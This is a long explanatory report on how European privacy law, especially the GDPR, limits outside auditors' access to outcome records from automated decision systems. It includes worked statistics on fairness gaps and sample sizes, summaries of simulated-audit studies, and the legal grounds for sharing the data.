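# Privacy law and outside access to outcome data from deployed AI

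## What an outside check of outcomes needs, and where privacy law enters

Banks, employers, welfare agencies and courts use automated systems to screen applications, rank candidates and score risks. Outcome data record what such a system decided, scored or showed, and what then happened to the people concerned. Anyone checking whether the system treats groups differently has to compare those records by group. But the records usually describe identifiable people, and privacy law limits who may see them and for what purpose.

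The operator, meaning the company or public body that runs the system and holds its records, can make the comparison itself. Outsiders have reasons not to rely on that. As Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, point out, organisations rarely share the results of internal audits, and the public does not regard those audits as independent. An outside auditor is a researcher, journalist, charity or regulator whom the operator has not hired. (Verma and colleagues also count audit firms as external. A firm working under contract to the operator is a second party in the scheme of Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, who keep "third-party" for auditors with no such tie.)

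### Why invented test cases are not enough

An auditor without records can still test a model by making up applicants. The auditor submits two applications that are identical except for the applicant's group and checks whether the results differ. According to Zaccour and colleagues, the French non-profit La Quadrature du Net used simulated claimants in 2023 to test the family allowance fund's fraud-detection system. It had no records from the system and could not query it, so it rebuilt the model from the little it knew and ran simulated typical claimants through the copy.

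A paired test of this kind can show whether the model reacts to the group itself. It cannot show how often the system refused real people in each group, because that also depends on who applies. Suppose a lender's model refuses everyone below a certain income and doesn't use ethnicity. Paired applications will always get the same decision. But if more applicants from one group have incomes below the cutoff, that group will still get more refusals, and only the records show how many more.

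The formal definition has this built in. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, write the gap as a difference between two averages:

gap = | average of f(x) over group B − average of f(x) over group A |

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for person x. The gap can change when the people change, even if the model stays the same. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers and found that extra queries and computing power helped an auditor estimate this gap more than seeing the model's internal layers did. But their populations were synthetic, so they did not have to find out who the real applicants were.

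The model is also only one part of what happens to an applicant. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited hiring at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, using about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. An analyst at the agency turns the employer's wishes into filters and keywords, a commercial platform called TalentClue returns profiles, and the analyst picks a shortlist without recording reasons. Men and women did equally well overall, but in mid-salary vacancies women were shortlisted at 0.786 times the men's rate. Candidates aged 55 and over did not appear in the records, although they made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. No test of the platform would have found that they were missing, since an invented 58-year-old might do well in its search. The gender gap in shortlisting changed over time, shrinking from 6.5 percentage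 points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022.

### Two measures and a worked example

The simpler measure, the difference in decision rates, is the share of one group that receives a given decision minus the share of the other group that receives it. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) uses the common name "demographic parity gap" for the absolute value of this difference. An auditor can calculate the difference without knowing whether any decision was right.

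The difference in error rates does require that knowledge. A system that decides applications can refuse someone who qualified or approve someone who did not. The auditor works out how often each mistake occurs in each group, then compares. (Zaccour and colleagues fold the two comparisons into one figure, the average odds difference, which is the mean of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates.)

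Take a system that decides 10,000 applications:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Refusals | 800 | 280 |
| Refusal rate | 10% | 14% |

The difference in decision rates is 4 percentage points. As a count of these 10,000 cases it is exact. As evidence of how the system tends to behave, it carries some chance variation. A rate p measured on n cases has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and for a difference between two separate groups the variances add:

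standard error = √(0.10 × 0.90 / 8,000 + 0.14 × 0.86 / 2,000) ≈ 0.00845, or 0.845 points

95% interval = 4 ± 1.96 × 0.845 ≈ 2.3 to 5.7 points

Zero lies well outside the interval, so chance is a poor explanation of the gap. Group B contributes about 84% of the variance because it is smaller.

A gap of this kind is a disparity, which may or may not be unlawful. One American rule of thumb, which Galdón-Clavell uses as a benchmark, flags a group if its success rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Here the approval rates are 86% and 90%, a ratio of 0.96, so the rule would not flag the gap.

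The refusal rates are also not enough to determine who was at fault. Suppose 90% of group A and 86% of group B qualified. The system could then have produced the same 4-point gap without making any errors. If instead 90% of each group qualified, only 200 people in group B should have been refused. The system refused 280, so it wrongly refused at least 80, or 4.4% of the 1,800 who qualified, and it might have wrongly refused no one in group A. The conclusion can depend on which measure is used, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes in discussing the dispute over COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending.

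### Personal, pseudonymised and anonymous data

Each of those counts is drawn from records about individual people. Europe's governing law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies only to personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. The United States has no single federal equivalent.

A person can be identified without being named. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), treats people as identified once somebody can distinguish them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. The board gives the example of a street camera that shows many people in black suits and many people walking dogs, but only one person in a black suit walking a dog. A row of data containing an applicant's age, district and date of application can single out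 that applicant in the same way.

In pseudonymised data, codes replace names and other direct identifiers, but someone keeps the information needed to reverse the replacement. The GDPR's definition, reproduced on the European Union Agency for Railways' *Pseudonymisation* page, requires that this information be kept separate and protected. Ireland's Data Protection Commission tells organisations that pseudonymised data are still personal data, whereas the GDPR does not apply to fully anonymised data, from which nobody can identify the individuals.

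Under the draft guidelines, the same file can be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another. In one of their examples, a hospital sends extracts from patient records to an independent research institute. The extracts do not identify anyone by themselves, and the institute decides for itself what to do with them. They are personal data for the institute if it could identify the patients by means it is reasonably likely to use. Those means include hiring a firm to re-identify the patients, if the institute could easily do so. The hospital also keeps its own duties, because the EU's Court of Justice has held that an organisation collecting personal data must tell people who will receive their data, even if the recipient cannot identify anyone.

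Totals can also reveal one person's result. If an operator publishes 280 refusals among 2,000 people and later 279 among the same people minus one, anyone who knows who dropped out can tell that this person was refused.

The EU has been negotiating whether to change its definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that in October 2026 the member states agreed to keep the existing definition in their position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Talks with the European Parliament had not yet begun.

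Data minimisation means collecting and sharing no more personal data than the purpose requires. Under the GDPR, personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary". "Adequate" matters to an auditor as much as "limited" does, because a file with too little data to answer the auditor's question also fails the purpose.

### Four requirements, and the rule that bears on each

| What the check needs | What it is for | Privacy rule |
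|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Both measures | Purpose limitation: data collected for one purpose may not serve an incompatible one |
| True outcomes | Error rates | Purpose limitation again, and limits on how long anyone may keep identifiable records |
| Protected attributes | Sorting people into groups | The ban on processing special category data unless an exception applies |
| Enough cases | A usefully narrow interval | Data minimisation |

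The GDPR treats scientific research and statistics as compatible with the original purpose of data collection if safeguards are in place, so purpose limitation need not prevent an operator from sharing decision records for those uses. The operator still needs a legal ground for sharing them.

True outcomes are harder to get. Nobody knows whether a refused borrower would have repaid. Barcelona Activa did not systematically collect what happened to candidates after it sent a shortlist to an employer. Where outcomes are recorded, a court or a tax office may hold them, and someone has to match two sets of records person by person. That requires a common identifier or code, which fully anonymous records lack.

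Discrimination law forbids unjustified differences based on protected attributes such as race, sex or disability. Some of these attributes, including ethnicity, health, religion and sexuality, are also special category data under the GDPR. Sex and age are not, and in practice data on them is often easier to get. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 38 practitioners, most of them in American technology companies. Most could get data on gender and age, but few had direct access to data on race outside employment, healthcare and parts of finance. One product manager said that at every assessment people ask, "Where's race?" Gender data can still be missing, as it was from 24% of the Barcelona records.

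Zaccour and colleagues found in simulated audits that estimates became unreliable below about 1,000 records. If the example above had a tenth as many cases in the same proportions, the interval would run from −1.2 to 9.2 points, and the auditor could no longer rule out a gap of zero.

### What each side stands to lose

The people in the records have good reason to want them kept private. A record that links a refused benefit claim to an ethnicity, an illness and a postcode could do real damage if an employer or a former partner saw it. The EDPB lists neighbours, rogue employees, unethical companies, cybercriminals and foreign intelligence agencies among those who might try to re-identify someone, and warns that the chance of success typically rises over time as techniques improve and more data become available. Records can also cause harm without a leak, because a file that sorts people by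 race to check for discrimination could also be used to profile them. Andrus and colleagues report that when one social media team asked users whether they would give more demographic information to improve the diversity of search results, the consensus was no.

People harmed by a system have a different problem, because each of them sees only one decision. In the example, the system refused 280 people in group B, but would have refused 200 at group A's refusal rate. None of the 280 can tell from a refusal letter that there were 80 extra refusals, or whether theirs was one of them. Finding this out requires comparing the groups, as the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights did in 2021 for the tax administration's childcare-benefit fraud algorithm. It used only group counts of correct and incorrect decisions, and its analysis became evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings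 against the government.

Even when a comparison of outcomes is finished, the people affected may not learn the results. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes a 2019–2020 audit of a model that scores children's risk for a national alert system in Latin America. The auditors had broad access to data under a confidentiality agreement and found systematic disparities. Their report remains unpublished, so the families may not know about these disparities.

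Non-binary candidates in Barcelona were shortlisted at less than a third of the rate for men, but there were only 285 of them, and Galdón-Clavell warns against relying on the figure. More detail about those 285 people would help explain the gap but would also make each of them easier to identify.

### Privacy, trade secrets and liability

Operators also refuse access to protect their trade secrets, rather than the people in the records. A ranking formula, for example, is not personal data. TalentClue's matching logic and any internal fairness tests were proprietary, and neither the agency nor the auditor could see them. The secrecy objection looks weaker against sharing outcome data than against access to the model, because a table of decisions by group reveals little about the formula. But the objection still has some force, since outsiders who can query a model may be able to reconstruct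 some of its characteristics, as Goyal and colleagues note.

Fear of liability is a separate matter. A manager told Andrus and colleagues that company lawyers weigh the benefits of testing for bias against the risk that the results leak or end up in litigation. Others said it is often easier not to collect the data. Companies express some of this caution as concern about privacy. Interviewees recalled data requests that stalled over whether the data were necessary. In *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) warn against letting privacy become a "scapegoat" for a lack of transparency.

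The remedy depends on the operator's actual objection. Pseudonymising the records lowers the risk to the people in them but does not protect a trade secret. A confidentiality agreement can protect the secret, but the EDPB accepts contractual promises only as a complement to technical protection against re-identification. Neither measure helps an operator worried that the auditor will find a disparity.

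## Deciding how much data the audit needs

An auditor has to decide how much data to request before arguing with an operator about privacy. Asking for every record gives the operator an easy reason to refuse, but too little data can lead the auditor to single out the wrong group, and the people in the data will then have lost some privacy for nothing.

### Four kinds of access

Group totals intrude least on privacy. To measure the refusal gap in the example, the auditor needs only four numbers: the applications and refusals in each group. Comparing error rates takes four counts per group (right and wrong approvals, right and wrong refusals), together called a confusion matrix. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only group totals for the childcare-benefit algorithm.

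An auditor who receives only totals can't break them down by another variable. At Barcelona Activa, the gender gap appeared only in mid-salary vacancies, so an auditor with one total for each gender would have missed it. The auditor also has to trust that the operator counted correctly.

Individual-level records that include the system's decisions solve the first problem and ease the second. Zaccour and colleagues give two examples of obtaining such records. The news organisation ProPublica got records with COMPAS scores through a public records request, and Koulish and Evans used court orders to get records from a risk tool for American immigration detention. Even such access can be incomplete. In one investigation, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports could only compare decision rates because its request for the true outcomes was refused on privacy grounds.

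Records that leave out the system's decisions intrude on people's privacy about as much as records that include them. They are less useful, because the auditor has to work out what the system would have decided, either by running the records through the model or by building a copy of it.

Querying a model shows how it behaves without exposing people's data. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* lists query access as typical for external researchers and civil society, while regulators may see some or all of the model's internals. But to estimate refusal rates, the auditor needs realistic inputs. In their 2016 audit of the predictive policing tool PredPol, Lum and Isaac used de-identified police records and a synthetic population.

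### Two simulated audits

Zaccour and colleagues tested how much an audit degrades when its data get worse, using two public American datasets. One covers 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015, and the other covers 221,702 New York residents with low incomes. In each test, a hypothetical operator trained a model on 70% of the data and a hypothetical auditor used the other 30% to measure the racial gap. The Georgia model predicted reoffending within three years, and the auditor received data on about 7,750 people. The New York model predicted public health insurance coverage, and the auditor received data on about 66,500 people.

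Repeating this over 100 random splits gave a baseline 95% interval for each gap. The researchers then damaged the auditor's data in five ways and checked how many of the new estimates still fell inside the baseline interval, and whether the auditor would still correctly conclude which group, if either, did worse. The trained models had fairly small gaps, so the researchers also created versions with large gaps by reassigning 95% of the people with a positive prediction to the disadvantaged group.

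These are the averages across both datasets and several fairness measures, for an auditor who has either totals or individual-level records with access to the model's outputs:

| Change to the auditor's data | Estimates inside the baseline interval |
|---|---|
| Noise added to totals (ε = 0.05), full audit set | 84% |
| Same noise, 1,000 people | 12% |
| 70% of records removed | 68% |
| 97% of records removed | 22% |
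| Weakest of 18 predictors removed | 60% |
| Six weakest predictors removed | 26% |
| 1% of key values missing in the disadvantaged group | 72% |
| 5% of key values missing in the disadvantaged group | 37% |
| Synthetic records in place of real ones | 4% to 9% |

**Noisy totals.** Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one person's record. Here it adds random noise to the counts. A smaller privacy budget, ε, means more noise and stronger protection. Zaccour and colleagues found noisy totals reliable at ε = 0.05 with more than 5,000 cases, but with 1,000 cases ε had to be about 0.5.

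"Reliable" here means that the auditor is unlikely to draw the wrong conclusion. The estimate may still be fairly inaccurate. With 1,000 people and ε = 0.5, between 8% and 63% of estimates fell inside the baseline interval, depending on the dataset and the size of the gap.

The same amount of noise distorts results more in a smaller sample. In the running example, the noise at ε = 0.05 moves each count by about 20 on average. That shifts the refusal rate by one percentage point when there are 280 refusals among 2,000 people, but by ten points when there are 28 among 200, which would be enough to hide a four-point gap.

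When the true gap in the parole data was 0.07, over 10% of samples of 1,000 and 25% of samples of 500 showed the gap in the wrong direction. These rates look too high for an audit of one fixed model. In a sample of 1,000 split into groups of about 575 and 425 people, a 7-point gap has a standard error of around 3 points, so chance should reverse the sign in roughly one sample in a hundred. The published figures pool estimates from 100 retrained models and from repeated resampling of each audit set, which probably explains most of the difference.

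Missing predictors and missing values matter when the auditor has to run the records through the model. If the file already contains the system's decisions, the operator can remove the predictors without changing the measured gap, so the decision column is the most valuable one an auditor can ask for.

The effect of missing weak predictors depends on the model. The parole estimates held up until five to seven weak predictors were missing, but the insurance estimates held up only until two or three were. In the versions with a large gap, the estimates failed sooner, and removing just the weakest predictor left only 12% of the parole estimates inside the baseline interval. Missing predictors pulled the estimates of large gaps towards zero, and an auditor who does not know the full list of predictors cannot detect this.

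The researchers deleted values of the five strongest predictors for the disadvantaged group only, to imitate uneven record-keeping. This created a gap between the groups where the model had treated them about equally, and slightly narrowed the gap where it was already large.

An auditor who has neither the model's decisions nor the ability to query it can train a copy, given the model's type and settings. Training uses up 70% of the auditor's data. In the parole case, the auditor would have needed about 160% more records for an average of 90% of estimates to fall inside the baseline interval. Copies were also more sensitive to missing data. With 1% of key values missing, 25% of estimates stayed inside the interval, compared with 72% for an auditor who could use the real model. These results assume accurate information about the model, which a reluctant operator is unlikely to supply.

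### The dispute over synthetic data

Synthetic data are records that a program generates to resemble real ones. They appeal to operators because no record belongs to a real person. Zaccour and colleagues tested four generators and advise against using any of them for audits. In the versions of the data with a large gap, almost no estimates fell inside the baseline interval. PrivBayes, a generator with a differential privacy guarantee, produced records that showed parity regardless of the true gap.

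*Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Yuan and Wang, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, but its results don't support it. Yuan and Wang generated 100 synthetic versions of a 1994 American census file and ran income-prediction models on them. One model's gap between men and women in predictions of high income was 19.3 percentage points on the real data and 1.1 points on the synthetic data. A second model's gap fell from 17.2 points to 0.5.

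They count this as a success because the average difference across six fairness measures stayed below 0.1. That average is a poor test because several of the measures were close to zero on the real data, so a generator that erased every disparity would have scored well on them.

The result follows from the method, because the generator keeps only the totals for each variable and the joint totals for the pairs of variables with the strongest links. If sex and income are not among those pairs, the generator preserves the connection between them only indirectly, through other variables. Yuan and Wang report that adding the pair of protected attribute and true outcome improves accuracy. An auditor could likewise insist that the generator keep the pair of group and decision. But the generator would then be preserving a noisy count of decisions by group, and the auditor might as well ask for those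 counts directly.

Under the proposal, the auditor also receives the real records, generates the synthetic ones, and then deletes the originals. This protects people if someone later breaks into the auditor's systems. It doesn't help if the operator won't trust the auditor with real records.

### How many cases, and from which group

Suppose the operator in the example offers a 10% sample, with 800 people from group A and 200 from group B. At that size, the interval runs from about −1 to 9 points, so the auditor cannot tell which group does worse. For this question, the four totals from the full file would give a more precise answer and protect privacy better, since the sample would disclose 1,000 individual rows.

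If the auditor does need rows, the mix of groups matters as much as the number. Most of the uncertainty comes from group B, so equal numbers from each group work better than a proportional sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point gap at the usual 95% level, the auditor needs:

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.14 × 0.86) / 0.04² ≈ 1,030

A sample with equal numbers from each group needs 2,060 people in all, while one in the original four-to-one proportions would need about 3,500. But the smaller sample includes 1,030 people from group B instead of 700, and they may have more to fear from a leak than people in group A.

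A data request should specify a minimum sample size for each group, not just a total. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) derives its sample sizes per group because a guarantee based on the total requires an assumption about the groups' proportions.

Measuring error rates takes data on more people, since each rate uses only part of a group. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out in *KAISEN* that a comparison of true positive rates depends on the number of positive cases in the smaller group, not on the group's size. In the example, if 90% of group B's 2,000 members qualified, only 200 did not. The rate of wrongful approvals is calculated from those 200, or from only 20 in the 10% sample, where the margin of error is up to 22 percentage points either way.

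*Same Model, Different People* (2026) includes a group only if it has at least 100 records with a known outcome, and compares error rates only if there are also at least 30 positive and 30 negative cases. These minimums are low, and one comparison by race in the paper's hospital data used 43 and 31 readmissions, which came from 38 and 24 patients. An auditor should ask for the number of people as well as the number of decisions, because repeated decisions about the same person add less information than decisions about different people.

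The same study reran the models under different numerical settings to check whether each model's pass or fail verdict on a fairness threshold changed. Of the 17 verdicts whose interval contained the threshold, 6 changed, while none of the other 43 did.

Some groups are too small to support any statistical conclusion. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculate how uneven the decisions must be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If a system refuses 30% of people overall, it would have to refuse at least six members of a ten-person group to reach that threshold. If it refuses half of people overall, it would have to refuse nine of the ten. If it refuses 90%, the group would need at least 35 members, all of them refused. This limit affects audits that combine attributes, such as ethnicity and disability, because each combination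 splits the data further.

Ferrara and colleagues use the ordinary interval when there are at least 30 refusals and 30 approvals both inside and outside the group. If any of these counts is lower, they use a Bayesian calculation, which does not rely on large samples. The 10% sample has only 28 refusals in group B, so the Bayesian calculation applies. It moves the interval by less than a percentage point here, and the interval still includes zero.

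### What queries can replace

An operator may offer queries instead of records, or an auditor may press to see inside the model. Goyal and colleagues compared how much each resource helps an audit. They used 1,650 classifiers, each with five inputs, including group membership. The simulated auditor was a small neural network, called a probe, that estimated the fairness gap from the answers to between 4 and 100 queries. The researchers varied the number of queries, the size of the probe (their measure of computing power) and how many of the classifier's layers the probe could see.

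| More of | Fall in the average error of the estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Queries | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Computing power | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Access to the model's internals | 0.01 to 0.03 |

The gain from queries applies to probes with at least 10,000 parameters, since very small probes could not benefit from the extra answers. The ranking makes sense because the model's outputs already contain what the auditor needs to calculate the gap, and the main difficulty is getting enough of them.

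The exact figures deserve less weight because they come from charts showing the best of 64 runs, on toy models with artificial data. The value of computing power may also be an artefact, because the probe had to learn from examples how to subtract one group's average decision from the other's. Anyone who knows the group and the decision for each query can do that subtraction on paper.

Access to the model's internals matters more if the operator might cheat. In a second experiment, Goyal and colleagues had a dishonest developer answer some queries with the model's response to a different input. A probe given only the final predictions detected this no better than chance. It did better when given the raw scores, and better still with the hidden layers. So an auditor should use any bargaining power to get more data if it trusts the operator's answers, but has reason to ask for more access to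 the model if it doesn't.

### Joining separate datasets

Sometimes the operator's data includes decisions but not protected attributes. If a census records those attributes and shares a variable with the operator's data, such as district or occupation, the auditor can at least work out which gaps in decisions between groups are possible.

Take the same 10,000 applications, and suppose the auditor knows only the refusals and the ethnic make-up in each of two districts:

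| | Applicants | In group B | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| District 1 | 6,000 | 300 | 540 |
| District 2 | 4,000 | 1,700 | 540 |

At one extreme, all the refusals were in group A. Group A's refusal rate is then 13.5%, group B's is zero, and the gap is −13.5 points. At the other extreme, the system refused all 300 members of group B in District 1 and 540 in District 2. Group B's refusal rate is then 42% (840 of 2,000), group A's is 3% (240 of 8,000), and the gap is 39 points. The true gap of 4 points lies in this range, but so do large gaps in either direction. The range would be narrow only if nearly everyone in each district belonged to the same group.

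*Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for an auditor who also knows how the model responds to each combination of inputs. In its example, a bank has data on savings and occupation, and a census has data on occupation and ethnicity. The method searches through the ways of combining all three variables that fit both sources, calculates the gap for each, and reports the highest, lowest and average gaps.

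Across 25,000 simulated cases, the bounds always contained the true gap. The average was nearly unbiased, with a mean error of −0.002, but its errors had a spread of 0.151 (about 15 percentage points), so a single estimate would be too imprecise to detect a 4-point gap. The simulations used only three binary variables, and the number of combinations grows exponentially as variables are added.

Another problem with real sources is that a census describes residents, not applicants. Ramineni and colleagues allowed for some mismatch by distorting the data in 24 of every 25 cases, but an auditor would still need evidence that the two populations are similar.

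The method is still worth trying before asking for personal data. If the whole range is above zero, the auditor has evidence of a gap without seeing anyone's record. If the range is as wide as the one above, the auditor can use it to show why public data are not enough, which helps meet the GDPR's requirement that processing personal data be necessary.

### Writing the request

An auditor can often make the request in two stages. In the first, the auditor asks for total applications and decisions by group over a stated period, with confusion matrices if true outcomes exist. The operator can add noise if it states ε and the number of cases. Zaccour and colleagues think operators should publish such totals by default to complement record-level access, not replace it.

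The second stage asks for individual-level records, and only if the totals leave a question open. For the example, it might contain:

- **Fields.** The decision, the group, the true outcome if the auditor is comparing errors, and any factor the auditor wants to hold constant, such as income band. Names, addresses, exact dates and the other predictors can stay with the operator.
- **Numbers.** About 1,030 different people from each group, chosen at random, with the calculation attached so that the operator can see why fewer would not do.
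- **Condition of the data.** The share of missing values in each field for each group, and a description of anything the operator removed, altered or generated.
- **A check on the sample.** Totals from the full file, so that the auditor can see whether the sample resembles it. An operator could pick records that make the system look fair, a risk that Zaccour and colleagues raise. The totals would expose a crude attempt, though not one in which the operator had altered both.

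The sample size has to fit the analysis the auditor plans. To test whether the gap persists among people with similar incomes, with the same precision in each of four income bands, the auditor would need roughly 4,120 people from group B. Group B has only 2,000, so the auditor has to either request all of them and accept wider intervals or use fewer bands.

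## European data protection law: the grounds for sharing and analysing records

The operator needs a legal ground to disclose the records, and the auditor needs a separate one to analyse them, however carefully the auditor words the request. An auditor who cannot identify anyone in the file may not need a ground, because the GDPR would not apply to the auditor's work.

### When a coded file is personal data for the auditor

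The leading judgment is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Case C-413/23 P*, usually called EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited the shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank to comment on whether they were owed compensation. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB should have told the commenters about Deloitte. A lower court annulled that finding in 2023, and the Court of Justice set aside that court's judgment in September 2025.

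The Court held that the comments, as expressions of personal opinion, related to the people who wrote them. For coded data, it applied the test in the EDPB's hospital example: whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned (Inside Privacy, *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data*). The duty to tell people about recipients depends instead on the collecting organisation's position at the time of collection, according to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025). An operator may therefore have to tell applicants that an auditor will receive their data, even if the auditor cannot identify them.

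The case arose under the privacy regulation for EU institutions. Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymisation the same way that regulation does, so the ruling carries over to companies.

Whether the file is personal data for an auditor depends largely on which columns it contains. The second-stage request in the example covers 2,060 people. If it asks for decision, group, true outcome and one of four income bands, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 possible combinations, averaging about 64 people each. Some combinations would contain far fewer, and the operator could merge or remove those. The auditor might then have no reasonable way to identify anyone. Adding a column for 50 districts raises the number of combinations to 1,600, and many people would be alone in theirs. An auditor who has to match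 the file to court or tax records should assume from the start that the data are personal.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data. White reports that under its amendment, data that could be used to identify someone would not necessarily have counted as personal. The EU's privacy regulators objected. The member states have agreed to keep the old definition and want to add standards for pseudonymisation instead. A June draft by the Council of the EU (2026) put such standards in a new Article 29a, with a paragraph on passing coded data onward, as an operator would in an audit. Tar (2026) reports in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* that Marina Kaljurand, who is drafting the European Parliament's position, also opposes changing the definition. The amendments were still only planned in mid-November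 2026, so the existing definition and EDPS v SRB continue to apply.

### A ground for each side

Article 6 of the GDPR lists the grounds on which anyone may process personal data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) treat an operator and an outside researcher who sets the research purpose as two controllers, meaning organisations that decide why and how to use the data. Each needs its own ground. The GDPR's presumption that research is compatible with the original purpose covers both.

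An operator can often share records on the same legal ground it first used to process them. A lender that processed applications on the basis of legitimate interest can usually share them on that basis too, once it has checked that the ground applies to the sharing. Consent and legal obligation are harder to extend. A borrower who consented to a credit check, for example, has not consented to a study of lending. A company that collected data to perform a contract may need to rely on legitimate interest instead when it shares the data.

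**Legitimate interest** is the most likely ground for a private operator or a charity. The interest can belong to someone else, so a bank may rely on the auditor's interest in the research. The bank must weigh that interest against the interests and rights of the people in the records. The EDPB says that scientific research can often carry significant weight in this balance because it benefits society. The bank must also consider the risks to applicants and what they could reasonably expect. Few loan applicants would expect a university to study the decision, but the auditor can ask a borrowers' organisation how applicants would view it.

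Safeguards can change the outcome of the balancing test, but only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. For example, an auditor's use of a secure environment may count if the law doesn't require it, whereas a compulsory risk assessment doesn't. If the remaining risks still outweigh the interest, the parties have to add safeguards and repeat the test, or find another legal ground.

**Public task** is the usual ground for public bodies, which cannot use legitimate interest for their official work. It requires a basis in EU or national law. The EDPB cites Finland's Data Protection Act, the French Research Code and Sweden's law on higher education as laws intended to provide that basis for research. A private body can also use this ground if the law covers its activities. A welfare agency asked for records should therefore check whether a law makes research, or helping with research,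 one of the agency's tasks.

**Consent** is often unsuitable, even though it looks like the most respectful choice. The EDPB advises against it if there is any doubt that people can freely say no, and mentions the unemployed and convicted persons among those who may not be able to. Consent can also distort the measurement. Suppose that half of the refused applicants in the example and 80% of the approved ones agree to take part. The refusal rates among participants would be 6.5% in group A and 9.2% in group B, so the 4-point gap would shrink to 2.7 points. If half of group B's refused applicants agreed and everyone else agreed at the 80% rate, group A would appear to do worse, with 10% refused compared with 9.2% in group B.

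Article 10 of the GDPR sets a separate rule for records of criminal convictions. A private auditor needs explicit authorisation in law or from a supervisory authority to process them, which would affect a European audit of a tool like COMPAS.

These grounds allow disclosure to the auditor but do not require it. A requirement to disclose has to come from a separate law, such as Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which applies to the largest online platforms.

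### Which audits count as scientific research

Calling an audit research doesn't make it so. The EDPB uses six factors, and presumes that a project meeting all of them is scientific research:

| Factor | What the EDPB looks for | Where an audit could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Method | A systematic approach with a hypothesis, or a stated aim for exploratory work | Searching the records until something newsworthy turns up |
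| Ethics | The ethical standards of the field | No ethics review |
| Verifiability | Methods and data open to criticism, normally through peer review, and shared results | A right for the operator to block publication |
| Independence | Freedom to choose the questions and publish, and qualified researchers | A conclusion fixed in advance |
| Objective | Adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing | Work that serves only a client |
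| Contribution | New knowledge, or existing knowledge applied in a new way | A routine compliance check |

A project is more likely to qualify the more factors it meets. One that misses a factor can still qualify, but the organisation has to justify this and document its reasons.

One of the EDPB's examples of research resembles an algorithm audit. A start-up that wants to study bias in generative AI works with a university department, submits the project to the university's ethics board, wins a grant that requires established methods and public results, and publishes a peer-reviewed paper. The EDPB counts this as research even though the company may profit from the findings. It does not count a retailer's marketing staff analysing customers' purchases and sharing the results with no one. An operator's secret internal test for bias would probably not count either, for similar reasons.

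A charity can qualify, because the guidelines name non-profit organisations among the bodies that may carry out research and accept proven experience in place of a doctorate. A campaigning charity will have more trouble showing independence, because researchers are supposed to work independently of their own prejudices as well as of outside pressure. It can strengthen its case by disclosing its position, fixing the analysis plan before it sees the records, and having a qualified researcher supervise the work. It should also refuse any clause that lets the operator suppress the results, since that would undermine the project's verifiability and independence, and therefore its legal status.

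A newspaper's audit could meet the same test if the newspaper published its methods and worked with academics. An ordinary investigation, with no research plan or ethics review, has a weaker claim. Separately, Article 85 of the GDPR obliges member states to exempt journalism from parts of the regulation where freedom of expression requires it. The exemptions differ between countries. They protect a journalist's use of records but do not entitle the journalist to receive them.

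Regulators rarely need research status, since they can rely on their statutory powers. A private auditor whose work doesn't qualify as research may still have a legitimate interest. But unless the work counts as statistics, the new purpose is no longer presumed compatible with the old one, and the operator has to compare the two and consider the effects on the people concerned. Research status also allows longer storage and some exceptions to people's rights. For instance, researchers may refuse to erase a person's data if erasure would seriously impair the project and they have suitable safeguards. Without that exception, people who ask for erasure could distort an audit just as people who withhold consent can.

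The guidelines may still change. The EDPB (2026) adopted them for consultation in April and took comments until 25 June 2026, so an auditor should check for a final version before quoting them to an operator. The presidency of the Council of the EU has also proposed a common legal definition of scientific research in the Digital Omnibus talks.

### The second permission for ethnicity, health and religion

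A legal basis under Article 6 is enough for an audit that compares women with men, or older applicants with younger ones. If the audit uses special category data, such as ethnicity, the organisation sharing the records and the auditor each also need an exception under Article 9(2). Article 9's ban on processing such data also covers sensitive information inferred from other data, so an auditor who guesses ethnicity from surnames still needs an exception.

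Article 9(2)(j), which covers scientific research and statistics, and Article 9(2)(g), which covers substantial public interest, lift the ban only if an EU or national law authorises the processing and sets safeguards. The EDPB lists research provisions from Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Iceland, Italy and Sweden, but did not check them. Germany's provision, section 27(1) of the Federal Data Protection Act, requires the researcher's interests to substantially outweigh those of the people in the data. Terms vary between countries, so an auditor comparing the same lender's decisions in two countries may have to satisfy two different laws.

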